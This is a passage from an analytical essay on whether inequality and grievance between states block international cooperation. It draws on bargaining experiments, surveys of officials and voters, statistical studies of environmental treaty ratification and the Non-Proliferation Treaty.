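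One game is not enough to generalise from. Yang and Konrath (2023) reviewed 100 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationship between economic inequality*. Some of these studies found that people help others less where inequality is greater, and some found the opposite.

If inequality reduces cooperation at the start, the damage could last. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2026) modelled a population in which less cooperation raises both the danger and the cost of cooperating, and the higher cost then discourages cooperation further. Complete failure was always a stable outcome, and where better outcomes were also stable, the starting conditions determined which one the population reached. This suggests that a bad start for any reason may be hard to reverse, but the players in the model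 are identical, so it does not show what inequality would do.

### Treaties among states that dislike inequality

Economists have also added inequity aversion to models of treaties. In Barrett's example, each of 100 countries could make a cut that cost it 2.5 and gave every country 1, and a stable treaty had three members. McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, consider players who dislike the gap between members and non-members. That gap is 2.5 in Barrett's example, because outsiders get the same benefit without paying. For larger groups, Fehr and Schmidt average the dislike over all the other players, so in a treaty of *k* countries each member gets

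*k* − 2.5 − 2.5*a*(100 − *k*)/99.

With an *a* of 0.47, a treaty of three would be worth about −0.65 to each member, so the three would not cut. A treaty of four would be worth about 0.36 to each. Four is therefore the stable size, because if one member left, the other three would stop cutting. The stable size rises to five if *a* is 1, and to twelve if *a* is 4. Resentment of free-riders makes the treaty larger because countries refuse to act unless more of the others do, which gives each member more reason to stay. But even twelve members would achieve only 12 per cent of the gains from full cooperation.

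Dislike of being ahead could have a much larger effect. A country that left a treaty of all 100 countries would gain 1.5 but end up 2.5 ahead of everyone else, so it would stay if its *g* were at least 0.6. If every country's *g* were that high, the treaty would be stable. However, Nunnari and Pozzi put the average *g* at only 0.33, and Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 40 per cent of people reach 0.6. Forty such countries could not sustain a treaty among themselves, because most of the countries they compare themselves with would be outside it.

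*International Environmental Agreements under Other-regarding Preferences* (Glaus and Winkler, 2026) studies countries that are materially identical but differ in how much they mind inequality. Among such countries, three with no resentment (*a* = 0) could form Barrett's small treaty while the more resentful ones stayed out. Resentment would then affect which countries joined more than how many did.

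Laboratory results partly support these predictions. *How social preferences influence the stability of a climate coalition* reports an experiment in which most players were inequality-averse. Their coalitions were usually larger than we would expect from self-interested players, but also unstable.

Concern about fairness can shrink a treaty's membership if the terms are unequal. A poor state with an *a* above one third would leave the 80–20 treaty even though it would lose 20 by leaving. Rules that seem neutral can cause problems too. In Lange (2002), *Heterogeneous International Agreements*, some countries want emissions per person to become more equal. With more than two countries, no uniform percentage cut makes all of them better off.

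Payments are more effective in this setting than in Barrett's. When a rich state gives 1 to a poor state that is behind it, the poor state gains 1 and the gap closes by 2, so the payment is worth 1 + 2*a* to the recipient and costs the giver only 1 − 2*g*. At the average estimates, the poor state values the payment at 1.94 and the rich state feels a loss of 0.34. But a rich state that thinks it deserves its advantage may have a *g* of zero, and would then feel the full cost. *Coalition Formation with Cooperation-Enhancing Transfers When Players Are Heterogeneous and Inequality-Averse* (2025) examines the effect of combining payments with inequity aversion.

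### Cooperation across nationalities

In other experiments, players know where their partner comes from. Dorrough and Glöckner (2016), in *Multinational investigation of cross-societal cooperation*, had representative samples from six countries play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Players' behaviour depended on differences in wealth, favouritism towards compatriots and which two countries were paired, but not on the distance between the countries.

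Players also relied on national stereotypes, which were often wrong, so a group can face mistrust that its behaviour doesn't justify. According to the Qatar Tribune's *Cross societal cliches influence willingness to cooperate*, players expected the Japanese to be very cooperative and the Israelis less so, but the Japanese cooperated less than expected and the Israelis were quite willing to share.

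*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, in which 18,411 people made 12 decisions each. Participants had 10 units of money and could give any number to a partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The average effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

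Romano and colleagues found that people favoured compatriots without trying to put foreigners at a disadvantage. The participants also expected compatriots to cooperate more, which fits the third view. A later analysis of the same data, *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, found that 48 per cent of people gave more to compatriots, but 32 per cent gave more to foreigners.

It is less clear whether people mistrust some foreigners more than others. In Romano and colleagues' study, cultural distance between nations did not predict differences in favouritism. But the University of Cologne's *People like to share* (2026) describes a study in 25 countries in which people were more generous to those from nations with similar cultures and stereotypes. Such a preference could make it harder for rich and poor countries to cooperate even if neither had wronged the other.

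### Stakes, students and history

Most of these experiments involve small sums, but larger ones may not change the results much. Fehr and Schmidt cite an ultimatum game in Indonesia in which the money equalled three months of the players' income, and 57 per cent of offers were still between 40 and 50 per cent of the total. Most of Romano and colleagues' participants made decisions about imaginary money, but real payments in Brazil, India and Poland made no significant difference. These experiments don't show how people would respond to an unfair offer if refusing it endangered their country.

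The timing of rewards may matter more. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that Milinski and colleagues found players cooperated less when the reward came weeks later, and even less when the benefit went to future generations. Ordinary collective-risk games, which pay out at the end, may therefore make climate cooperation look easier than it is.

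Students are not typical either. Cochard and Flage found that non-students were more generous than students when dividing losses, leaving the other player about 12 percentage points more of the sum. Researchers have separately studied diplomats and other elites to see whether trained negotiators resemble either group.

The most serious gap in these experiments is that the players have no history with one another. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, players enter the laboratory as equals who know nothing about one another, so an equal split is the natural standard of fairness. States disagree about what the standard should be and about who owes what for the past. Even in Tavoni and colleagues' game, a computer made the early payments, so the rich players had done nothing wrong.

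A better test of grievance would let one player harm another and then offer a deal that benefited both. Researchers could compare how often harmed players refused with how often players refused after losing the same amount by chance. To test for generalised mistrust, they could see whether harmed players also refused good offers from the offender's compatriots, who had done no harm.

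## Do governments and negotiators care about fairness?

A government's position on a treaty depends on the officials who set it, the negotiators who argue for it and the voters who may punish the government for it. Researchers cannot run a controlled ultimatum game between two governments, so they have studied these groups separately, mostly in rich countries.

### Experienced officials refuse low offers

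Theories of international bargaining usually assume that professionals are more self-interested than ordinary people. In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) tested this assumption on 102 senior American policy and business figures with an average of 21 years of relevant experience. Sixty-seven had served in government, including former members of the House of Representatives and State Department officials. The others came from companies, think tanks and non-governmental organisations.

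The players bargained in pairs over a $100 lottery prize. Each proposed a split and separately named the smallest share they would accept. On average, the elites offered $43 and demanded at least $31, while 132 students offered $39 and demanded at least $25.

A demand of 31 per cent implies an *a* of about 0.8 in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, compared with 0.5 for the students' 25 per cent. A government with that *a* would reject an 80–20 treaty if both states would otherwise get nothing, but accept it if both would otherwise lose 50.

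The elites were more patient than the students and better at anticipating other players' moves. In both groups, players with these qualities settled for less, so the elites should have demanded less than the students. Experience seems to explain why they demanded more, since the longest-serving elites demanded the most. Those elites also tended to be older, but age made little difference to demands among 1,007 people recruited online.

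The elites may reject low offers more from a habit learned through experience than from a sense of justice, though either motive could block a treaty. A diplomat who deals with the same people for years gains from a reputation for refusing bad offers, and may keep refusing them even when nobody will find out. LeVeck and colleagues mention research in which people who rejected low offers were no more generous in other games.

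The long deadlock over climate change may resemble a rejected offer in the ultimatum game, because even a very unequal agreement would probably leave nearly every country better off than no agreement. The deadlock is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a government that rejects a climate text may be holding out for a better one, which a player in the game cannot do.

Serving politicians seem less demanding overall. *How Do Politicians Bargain?* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,109 of them in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States to divide an imaginary 1,000 euros, dollars or francs. They offered 54 per cent on average and demanded 26 per cent, about as much as the public does. But they demanded 29 per cent from fellow politicians in their own party and 34 per cent from those in a rival party. LeVeck's elites, who knew they were facing other elites,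 demanded a share between those two figures.

The higher demand on rivals shows that decision-makers may ask more of someone they know only as a member of an opposing camp. The higher demand probably reflects dislike more than mistrust, since the other player has made no promise to break. Nobody has yet run the same test on officials from countries with a history of grievance.

### How much depends on the individual

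Kertzer and Rathbun (2015), in *Fair is Fair*, studied whether differences in people's concern for fairness help explain why some negotiations fail. They first had players choose how to share points with a stranger, such as 550 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 each. They classed players who mostly chose equal shares as "prosocial" and the rest as "proself".

In the bargaining game that followed, the player making the offers was weak in the first round and strong in any later ones. Prosocial and proself players both offered less once they were strong, but prosocial players cut their offers by slightly less, 3.6 points on average compared with 4.1. Kertzer and Rathbun attribute about 60 per cent of the variation in first-round failures to differences between players, and most of that to the player who received the offer.

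Prosocial players who kept meeting selfish partners began to bargain selfishly too. This is closer to a grievance than anything in a single-round game, because the players were responding to how others had treated them. A negotiator who takes a hard line may therefore be someone who would have preferred a fair deal.

Kertzer and Rathbun also studied British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars. They regard Britain's Labour governments as generally prosocial, with one major exception. In 1929 the finance minister, Philip Snowden, objected that a plan for German reparations gave Britain too small a share of the most secure payments compared with France. The cabinet had approved an attempt to get more, but it was willing to negotiate and expected Snowden to report back if he met resistance. Snowden refused to negotiate and did not report back. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald sent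 him a rebuke, which the whole conference learned about because it was not sent secretly.

### Fair procedures in real negotiations

Cecilia Albin, a political scientist who studies negotiation, distinguishes the justice of a deal's terms from the justice of the talks that produce it. In fair talks, everyone affected is represented and gets a hearing, the way decisions are made is open, and the result isn't imposed. Albin (2002) argued that negotiations over global public goods would be more effective if negotiators took both kinds of justice more seriously.

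*Procedures matter* (Albin and Druckman, 2014) examined 22 trade negotiations and found that fair procedures were very strongly correlated with effective agreements. Fair terms made a difference only where the procedures were also fair. The pattern was less consistent in 20 environmental negotiations. Fair procedures were associated with better results in large multilateral negotiations but worse results in small negotiations, and fair terms were only moderately associated with success. Druckman and Wagner report that peace agreements lasted longer when their terms followed principles of equality.

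These correlations may partly reflect reverse causation. Governments whose interests already coincide can more easily be open and polite, while those whose talks are heading for failure may turn to secret deals. The environmental sample also included only negotiations with an outcome that researchers could assess, so it is weak evidence about talks that collapsed early or never began. Still, the trade results are some of the best evidence that fairness matters in practice.

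### Principles that follow costs

States that chose fairness principles only on their merits would have no reason to favour the ones that cost them least. In *On the Self-serving Use of Equity Principles in International Climate Negotiations*, Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2007) compared the principles that states seemed to favour with what each would cost them. In 2004 they emailed 1,695 people involved in climate policy, using addresses from UN documents, and 230 replied. Respondents judged which of four principles for sharing the burden was most important to the European Union, Russia, the United States and the G77, a bloc of developing countries that negotiates together with China.

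The first rule would give every person in the world an equal right to emit. The second would require every country to cut its emissions by the same percentage. The "polluter pays" rule would divide the costs in proportion to emissions, and the "ability to pay" rule would divide them in proportion to national income.

The table shows the annual cost of each rule in 2020, in billions of dollars at 2000 prices. The costs are based on the paper's projections at a carbon price of $80 a tonne. Negative costs are gains. The percentages show the share of respondents who named the rule as most important to that country or bloc.

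| | Equal emissions per person | Equal percentage cuts | Polluter pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 53 (12%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (55%) | 9 (11%) |
| G77 and China | −197 (38%) | 19 (8%) | 26 (23%) | 26 (31%) |
| Russia | 27 (8%) | 1.7 (44%) | 2.9 (22%) | 2.0 (26%) |
| United States | 121 (18%) | 13 (53%) | 11 (24%) | 10 (5%) |

For three of the four parties, the rule that respondents named most often was also the cheapest. The United States was the exception, but its three cheapest rules cost about the same. Self-interest explains the lower rankings less well. Respondents thought that developing countries cared more about ability to pay than about equal percentage cuts, although a rule based on ability to pay would cost those countries more. They may have expected an exemption for the poor, which would have removed their costs under either rule.

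About half of the respondents (53 per cent) also thought the EU strongly supported exempting poor countries, which would have raised the EU's own costs. Lange and colleagues point out that an exemption would have cost the EU fairly little, while it would have cost the United States and Russia much more.

The survey measured how respondents saw each side's position, and some may have guessed that position from what would be cheapest for that side. Of those who answered, 94 per cent thought self-interest played an important role in the American choice of principle, 86 per cent in the developing countries' choice and 63 per cent in the EU's.

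Each side also saw the other as more self-interested than the other saw itself. Among EU respondents, 97 per cent thought self-interest was important to the developing countries' position, compared with 75 per cent of respondents from those countries. Similarly, 71 per cent of respondents from developing countries thought self-interest was important to the EU's position, compared with 52 per cent of EU respondents.

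Respondents from the EU and from developing countries also disagreed about what developing countries wanted. EU respondents most often named equal emissions per person (48 per cent), which would have brought those countries a large gain. Respondents from developing countries most often named polluter pays (37 per cent), which would have brought them a cost. Counting emissions since 1860 would have lowered that cost from $26 billion to about $14 billion, but equal emissions per person would still have left developing countries far better off. This suggests that developing countries cared about responsibility for the problem as well as money, unless their respondents were describing their own side too favourably.

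### How a self-serving belief can be sincere

People may sincerely believe a claim that benefits them. Psychologists use the term "self-serving bias" for the tendency to believe that what benefits us is also fair.

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) showed how self-serving views of fairness can prevent a deal. Pairs of people received the same evidence about a road accident and tried to settle the resulting lawsuit, one representing the injured party and the other the defendant. Before bargaining, each guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. Those representing the injured party guessed higher, although exaggerating could only cost them the bonus. When people knew their role before reading the evidence, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent when they learned it afterwards.

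The people in this experiment sincerely believed their demands were fair, which made agreement harder. Someone who believes that a neutral judge would award them 60 per cent of the gains may see an offer of 45 per cent as an attempt to cheat. If both sides think this way, each takes the other's honest demand as a sign of bad faith, and a disagreement over money leaves both with a grievance. The climate survey fits this account, since each side thought the other was more selfish than the other believed itself to be.

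Unlike the people who learned their role late, states know from the start which side they are on. But they may find it easier to agree on a rule before they know who will have to pay. Agreeing early is a practical version of Bernstein's proposal that negotiators imagine not knowing which country they represent.

### Strategic complaints need a receptive audience

Lange and colleagues interpret appeals to fairness as purely tactical. In their model, each state pushes for a deal that favours it, and an accepted principle on its side strengthens its position. If two equally powerful states are dividing 100 and neither appeals to a principle, each gets 50. If one can cite a principle that would give it 80, and the model weights that principle as heavily as the two states' combined bargaining power, that state gets about 60.

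In talks among several states, a state can gain by supporting a principle that hurts it, as long as the principle hurts a powerful rival more. For example, the EU might benefit from supporting equal emissions per person, because the United States emits far more per person than the EU does.

The model assumes that principles affect the outcome, and its creators accept that they have not explained why. If every government were indifferent to fairness and knew that the others were too, a complaint about unfairness would gain nothing. Even an insincere complaint can therefore work only if somebody takes fairness seriously, whether a foreign government, a mediator or voters at home. This weakens the argument that appeals to fairness merely reflect interests.

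### What voters will accept

Trager argues in *A Preference for War* that people often judge an outcome as much by whether it seems fair as by what they get from it, and that this changes leaders' incentives in international disputes. A leader who doesn't personally care about fairness may still have to reject a treaty that voters regard as an insult.

President Obama said that "free riders aggravate me" and warned Britain to pay its fair share of military spending (*What's Fair in International Politics?*, 2020). The published version of that paper, by Powers, Kertzer and colleagues (2022), uses a national survey to separate two ideas of fairness. Some Americans emphasise equality, while others emphasise equity, meaning rewards in proportion to contributions. Those who emphasise equality are more sensitive to burden-sharing. *Fair Play?* (Brutger and Rathbun, 2020) found that both ideas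 affect Americans' support for trade deals. Different voters could therefore find the same treaty unfair for opposite reasons.

Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design*, asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between imaginary agreements whose features varied at random. This method shows how much each feature matters without asking people directly whether they care about fairness. People preferred agreements that cost less, included more countries, imposed a small penalty on violators and divided the costs according to a well-known principle of fairness. The results give some support to all three views of what prevents agreement, since people responded to fairness, their own costs and protection against cheating.

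Gampfer, Bernauer and Kachi (2014) used the same method in the United States and Germany to study support for payments to help poor countries deal with climate change. Support was higher when other rich countries contributed and when donors and recipients decided together how to spend the money. Voters in rich countries therefore seem willing to give recipients some control, which would also address a common complaint from the global South.

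Voters who resent free-riders do not necessarily want their own country to abandon its climate efforts, which is encouraging for climate treaties. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, Tingley and Tomz (2014) surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries and found little support for burning more fossil fuel because other countries did. People preferred to punish polluting countries by other means, such as economic sanctions and public criticism, especially if those countries were violating a treaty.

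*Majority Support for Global Redistributive and Climate Policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) surveyed 8,000 people in France, Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States about a worldwide limit on emissions that would fund an equal payment to every person on Earth. About three-quarters of European respondents and more than half of American respondents supported the scheme, even though they were told it would leave the average person in their country worse off.

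This is hard to reconcile with Posner and Weisbach's belief that Americans would not accept a heavy burden on moral grounds, because the scheme rests on equal emissions per person, the most expensive rule for the United States in the table above. To check whether respondents were exaggerating their support to look generous, the researchers also asked people only how many policies on a list they supported, not which ones, and found no clear sign of exaggeration. But people give up nothing by supporting a scheme in a survey, and support might fall once opponents began to campaign against it.

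### The missing evidence from aggrieved countries

Most of these surveys measure whether people in rich countries would pay more. Roberts and Parks's theory depends on whether people in poorer countries would refuse a treaty that helped them but seemed unjust, and there is much less evidence about that. Fabre and colleagues also draw on a survey of more than 40,000 people in 20 countries, including India, Indonesia and South Africa, which found substantial support for global climate policies and for taxing the very rich to help poor countries. But the survey left out the poorest countries, and people who support a fair scheme might also accept an unfair one if it were the only one available.

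Opinion in poorer countries is unlikely to be uniform. *Fairness in International Trade Negotiations* (2006) predicts that different groups of developing countries will have different ideas of fairness as well as different interests. A useful survey would describe a treaty that clearly benefits the respondent's country, vary how unequal its terms are, and tell some respondents that the countries gaining most caused the problem it addresses.

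### Sincere, strategic or both

The evidence supports both sincere and strategic grievance, but in different parts of a negotiation. The climate survey suggests that self-interest strongly influences which fairness principle a state adopts. The evidence of sincerity is better for how people respond to a low offer, because experienced officials turned down money when they could not bargain for more. But they were deciding for themselves, over small sums. None of these studies includes a case of a government refusing a final offer that it knew would benefit its country.

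A strategic grievance can also become a sincere one. A government may start complaining to get better terms, and in doing so persuade its own voters that the country is a victim. If it later wants to accept a compromise, those voters may not let it. Changing their minds is harder than restraining a negotiator, which Snowden's cabinet could do by telegram.

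## Do disadvantaged states join fewer treaties?

Poorer states join fewer environmental treaties than richer ones. *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of the statistical research by Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, reports that high-income countries had ratified an average of 57 per cent of the treaties open to them, compared with 43 per cent for developing countries and 36 per cent for the least developed. Most of this research concerns the environment, where there are thousands of agreements to compare. There are too few treaties on nuclear weapons and pandemics to study with the same methods.

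The gap alone does not show that resentment keeps poorer states out.

### A narrow export base

Roberts, Parks and Vásquez (2004), in *Who Ratifies Environmental Treaties and Why?*, tried to explain treaty membership by each country's place in the world economy. They recorded which of 22 treaties each of 192 nations had joined by April 1999. They combined these records into a single score using factor analysis, which identifies groups of treaties that the same countries tend to join. The score is based on the strongest such pattern, which involved 16 of the treaties. Spain had joined all 16, while Bhutan and Kyrgyzstan were among the few countries that had joined none. The pattern accounted for only 21 per cent of the variation in which countries joined which treaties.

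The study measured disadvantage with a UN index of how heavily a country relies on a narrow range of exports, which it treated as a legacy of colonial rule. It then examined how narrow exports might affect treaty membership through other features of a country. Countries with narrower exports had fewer non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and countries with fewer NGOs joined fewer treaties. Measured in standard deviations, a unit for how widely countries differ from one another, the link between narrow exports and NGOs was −0.633, and the link between NGOs and treaty membership was 0.980. Multiplying them gives an effect through NGOs of −0.62. The total indirect effect was −0.89, and less accountable governments explain most of the remainder. The direct effect of narrow exports was +0.30, so the overall effect was −0.59.

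Roberts and colleagues say this total explains nearly six-tenths of a nation's propensity to sign. More exactly, a country whose exports are one standard deviation narrower tends to score 0.59 standard deviations lower on the index. The simple correlation between export dependence and index score is −0.583. Squaring that gives the share of the variation in countries' scores that export dependence alone accounts for, about 34 per cent.

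The export index measures a country's position in the world economy, not its resentment of that position. India, whose negotiators have often complained of unfair terms, had joined nine of the 16 treaties, while Kuwait, a rich oil exporter with less obvious cause for complaint, had joined four. Roberts and colleagues suggest that poor countries may stay out because they think the terms are unjust, but also mention lack of money and staff, and frustration at broken promises of aid. They did not test which of these reasons mattered.

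Among countries with similar numbers of NGOs and similarly accountable governments, those with narrower exports joined slightly more treaties. This positive direct effect fits poorly with the theory that resentment keeps disadvantaged states from joining. However, the estimate may be unreliable, because countries with narrow exports nearly always have few NGOs, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

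Bellelli and colleagues object that a count of treaties partly reflects how many a country has reason to join. Ten of the 22 treaties concerned the sea or whaling, including one that protected only the Mediterranean, so landlocked countries such as Bhutan and Kyrgyzstan had less reason to join them. Even when researchers count only the treaties open to each country, landlocked developing countries have a ratification rate of 32 per cent, lower than that of the least developed countries as a group. Geography therefore seems to explain some of the low participation that might look like refusal by poor countries.

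### Following countries over time

Later researchers followed each pairing of a country and a treaty year by year until the country ratified. This method uses the timing of ratification and accounts for both the country's characteristics and the treaty's contents. *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification* (Spilker and Koubi, 2016) applied it to about 160 countries and 220 treaties between 1950 and 2000.

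Richer countries were still more likely to ratify, but the difference was modest. If two countries have economies of the same size and one is twice as rich per head, Spilker and Koubi's results imply that the richer country's odds of ratifying a treaty in a given year are about 9 per cent higher. The treaty's terms and the country's ratification rules mattered more. The odds were about 73 per cent higher for a treaty that promised assistance to developing countries than for one that promised none. They were about a third lower in countries whose constitutions require a legislative supermajority for ratification, a rule unrelated to grievance.

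Countries also influence one another's decisions to ratify treaties. *A Comparison of International and Domestic Sources of Global Governance Dynamics* (2010), which covers 180 countries and 255 treaties, reports that a country's links with the rest of the world generally affected ratification more than its income or how democratic it was. Bellelli and colleagues estimate that a country's probability of ratifying rises by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratify. A state might therefore join despite a grievance because its neighbours have joined, or stay out because an aggrieved neighbour has stayed out.

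The survey also describes a study by Cazals and Sauquet of 41 global agreements between 1976 and 1999. Developing countries tended to ratify shortly before elections, apparently to win votes, while rich countries tended to ratify soon after them. Leaders in developing countries would have little reason to ratify before elections if most of their voters saw environmental treaties as a trap set by rich countries.

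### What treaties offer and demand

*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) compared treaties instead of countries. It counted how many states had ratified each of 211 global environmental treaties by 2006, adjusting for how long each had been open. The table shows how the number of ratifications differed between treaties with a given feature and otherwise similar treaties without it.

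| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |
| Assistance for any member | +79% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Monitoring | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Enforcement | +6% (not statistically significant) |
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

The first figure means about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Assistance probably doesn't cause all of that difference. Negotiators tend to include it in treaties that need both rich and poor members, and such treaties might attract many states anyway. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge this problem and could not correct for it. But they found that assistance had a stronger effect among the poorest quarter of countries, as we would expect if assistance leads poor countries to join.

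The finding does not show whether assistance works by serving a state's interests, adding capacity or easing a grievance. The data record only whether a treaty's text promised help, not how much anyone paid or what the payment was called.

Monitoring and enforcement should make states more likely to join a treaty if they mainly fear being cheated, and less likely if they mainly want to protect their independence. Bernauer and colleagues found no clear effect in either direction. They concede that many of the provisions may be too weak to matter, in which case the result is little evidence of how strong inspection would affect membership.

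Spilker and Koubi reached a less encouraging result using the same classification of treaty texts. They called a treaty "hard" if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. The odds of ratification were almost 24 per cent lower for hard treaties. The numerical targets may account for much of this difference, because the label combines several features. Together, the two studies tentatively suggest that the kind of monitoring found in environmental treaties does not by itself deter states from joining.

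### Do poorer members hold back stronger treaties?

Poor states might join a treaty and then resist making it stricter. Böhmelt (2026), in *Dynamic environmental agreements and lower income countries*, examined this using data on 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015. Members had amended almost 16 per cent of them at least once, and most amendments were probably meant to protect the environment better. Böhmelt classed a treaty as "lower income" if the average income of its original members put it in the bottom half. Between 560 and 592 treaties had enough data for the analysis.

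Whether lower-income treaties are more likely than others to have an amendment depends on how much their members trade. When members' trade (exports plus imports) was worth about 12 per cent of GDP, lower-income treaties were almost 25 percentage points more likely to have an amendment, and they remained more likely to have one up to a trade share of about 22.5 per cent. They were less likely to have one above about 40.5 per cent, a range that includes the average share in the data, around 53 per cent. At the highest levels of trade, the predicted chance of an amendment was below 5 per cent for lower-income treaties and above 40 per cent for the rest. The result for low trade is less secure, because Böhmelt found no significant difference there in another calculation.

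Böhmelt's coefficients also suggest that if members' trade is 10 per cent higher, the probability of an amendment falls by about 1 percentage point in lower-income treaties and rises by about 1 point in the others. He estimates a fall of about 2 points in lower-income treaties, but that seems to be the difference between the two groups.

Böhmelt's explanation is based on interests. Poor countries often suffer most from environmental damage, so they have reason to want stricter rules. Niger, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, for example, have called for a binding agreement on drought. But a country whose economy depends on polluting exports has reason to resist them. His example is Mozambique, which has become a major exporter of natural gas.

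The low-trade result, as far as it can be relied on, is evidence against the idea that mistrust born of poverty is enough to hold treaties back. If it were enough, poorer members would resist amendments even when they trade little. The result does not rule out resentment among heavy traders, since Parks and Roberts trace much of the South's mistrust to its experience of world trade.

The study has two other limits as a test of grievance. Average income does not show whether a treaty is among poor neighbours, with no rich member to resent, or includes both rich and poor states. The data also record whether members passed an amendment, but not who proposed or opposed it, and Böhmelt notes that rich donors may have pushed for some of the changes.

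### Why the statistics cannot isolate grievance

Some treaties have so many members that membership varies little between states. By April 1999 the climate convention had 177 parties, the biodiversity convention 174 and the Montreal Protocol 167. If aggrieved and contented states have all joined, researchers cannot use membership to find a difference between them. They can still compare how long each state took to ratify, but a delay may be due to a slow parliament rather than resentment. The data also leave out treaties that collapsed during negotiation.

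Grievance is also hard to separate from capacity and interest. A country that depends on a few exports is likely to have a less accountable government, fewer NGOs and a more damaged environment, and it may well have grievances too. Statistical controls compare countries that differ in one of these respects and are alike in the others, but there are few such countries. Controlling for income can even hide the effect researchers are looking for. If inequality causes grievance, as Roberts and Parks believe, comparing only countries with similar incomes also removes much of the difference in grievance.

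The most basic problem with these studies is that they measure income, exports and trade, not grievance. Ratification is not a reliable sign of satisfaction either, because a state that depends on a major power may ratify a treaty it resents or stay out of one it considers fair. Bellelli and colleagues describe research by Schneider and Urpelainen on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms that the European Union supported and the United States opposed. The more a country depended on one of the two powers, the more closely it followed that power's position.

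### What a better test would look like

Researchers would first need a measure of perceived wrongs that changes over time. They could build one from opinion surveys, government speeches, or events such as a broken promise of aid. They could then compare the same country before and after a change, so that its geography and colonial past could not explain the result.

Suppose a group of countries ratified 50 per cent of new treaties in the five years before a donor broke a promise to them, and 40 per cent in the five years after. Over the same period, the rate in similar countries that had received no such promise fell from 50 to 48 per cent. The broken promise would account for about 8 points of the 10-point fall. Some of that effect might be due to the lost money, so researchers would also need to look at countries that lost as much aid without being wronged, for example because of a recession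 in the donor country. To detect generalised mistrust, they could check whether ratification of low-cost treaties in unrelated fields also fell.

Votes and reservations could reveal more than ratifications. A state that joins a treaty with a reservation declines to be bound by part of it, so the reservation shows which terms the state objects to. Unlike Böhmelt's data, votes on amendments would show which members wanted stricter rules. States also vote repeatedly, so their votes can vary even when every state is a member.

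But voting has few consequences for a government, so it may vote in protest against a treaty that it still obeys. Researchers would therefore need to check whether states that voted in protest later paid their contributions and met their targets. Many treaty bodies also decide by consensus instead of voting, so the best record of who objected and why may be what delegates said in the meeting.

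## Did the unequal nuclear bargain weaken non-proliferation?

Delegates at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings have complained for decades that the treaty's terms are unfair, yet nearly every state has joined it and only North Korea has left. This makes it the hardest case to reconcile with the view that inequality between states prevents agreement.

### An openly unequal treaty

The treaty allows only five members to have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, all of which tested one before 1967. The other members promise never to acquire any, and they let international inspectors check their nuclear plants. In return they get access to civil nuclear technology, and the five promise in Article VI to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome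 amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

The treaty's promise not to acquire nuclear weapons is much easier to break than its promise to disarm. A state without nuclear weapons breaks its promise by building a single bomb. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, so the five nuclear-weapon states can modernise their arsenals and still claim to comply. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *The NPT after New York* observes that many other members see this as a breach of the treaty's spirit.

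In the 1960s, forecasters thought that 20 to 25 states might soon have nuclear weapons, but only nine have them today. Scheinman (2021) notes that researchers attribute the lower number to several causes besides the treaty's rules, including cooperation between the major powers and American promises to defend allies.

A state can resent the treaty and still have good reason to stay, because leaving would not take away the five powers' weapons. Suppose membership is worth 10 to a state, mainly because its neighbours also go without the bomb, and 30 to each nuclear power. If the state leaves and its neighbours start building bombs, its benefit falls to 0 while the nuclear powers still get 30. This widens the gap from 20 to 30, so a state that dislikes being behind has even less reason to leave than one that cares only about its own gain. It could close the gap only by building a bomb itself,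 which is expensive and might provoke an attack.

### The linkage argument

Unfairness might still make members less willing to strengthen or enforce the treaty. *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (Knopf, 2012) examines the "linkage" argument that slow disarmament by the nuclear powers weakens other states' support for non-proliferation.

In a policy brief the following year, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, Knopf separated two forms of the argument. In a direct link, a nuclear power's weapons or policies lead another state to build nuclear weapons. In an indirect link, states that feel cheated refuse to help enforce the rules, which makes it easier for others to build a bomb. Most critics think neither link exists, because states seek the bomb for other reasons, such as fear of a regional rival. Some expect American disarmament to have the opposite effect,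 by making allies doubt American protection and want their own bombs.

Knopf thinks unfairness is the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and non-proliferation. The nuclear powers have asked other members to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, before keeping their side of the original bargain. Knopf argues that anger at this could lead some states to refuse, even though the spread of nuclear weapons would harm them, much as players in the ultimatum game reject a low offer. This would limit the treaty's depth, since these states would remain members but decline to do more. But a state may also refuse wider inspections because of their cost or to protect commercial secrets, and its diplomats could blame slow disarmament whatever the real reason.

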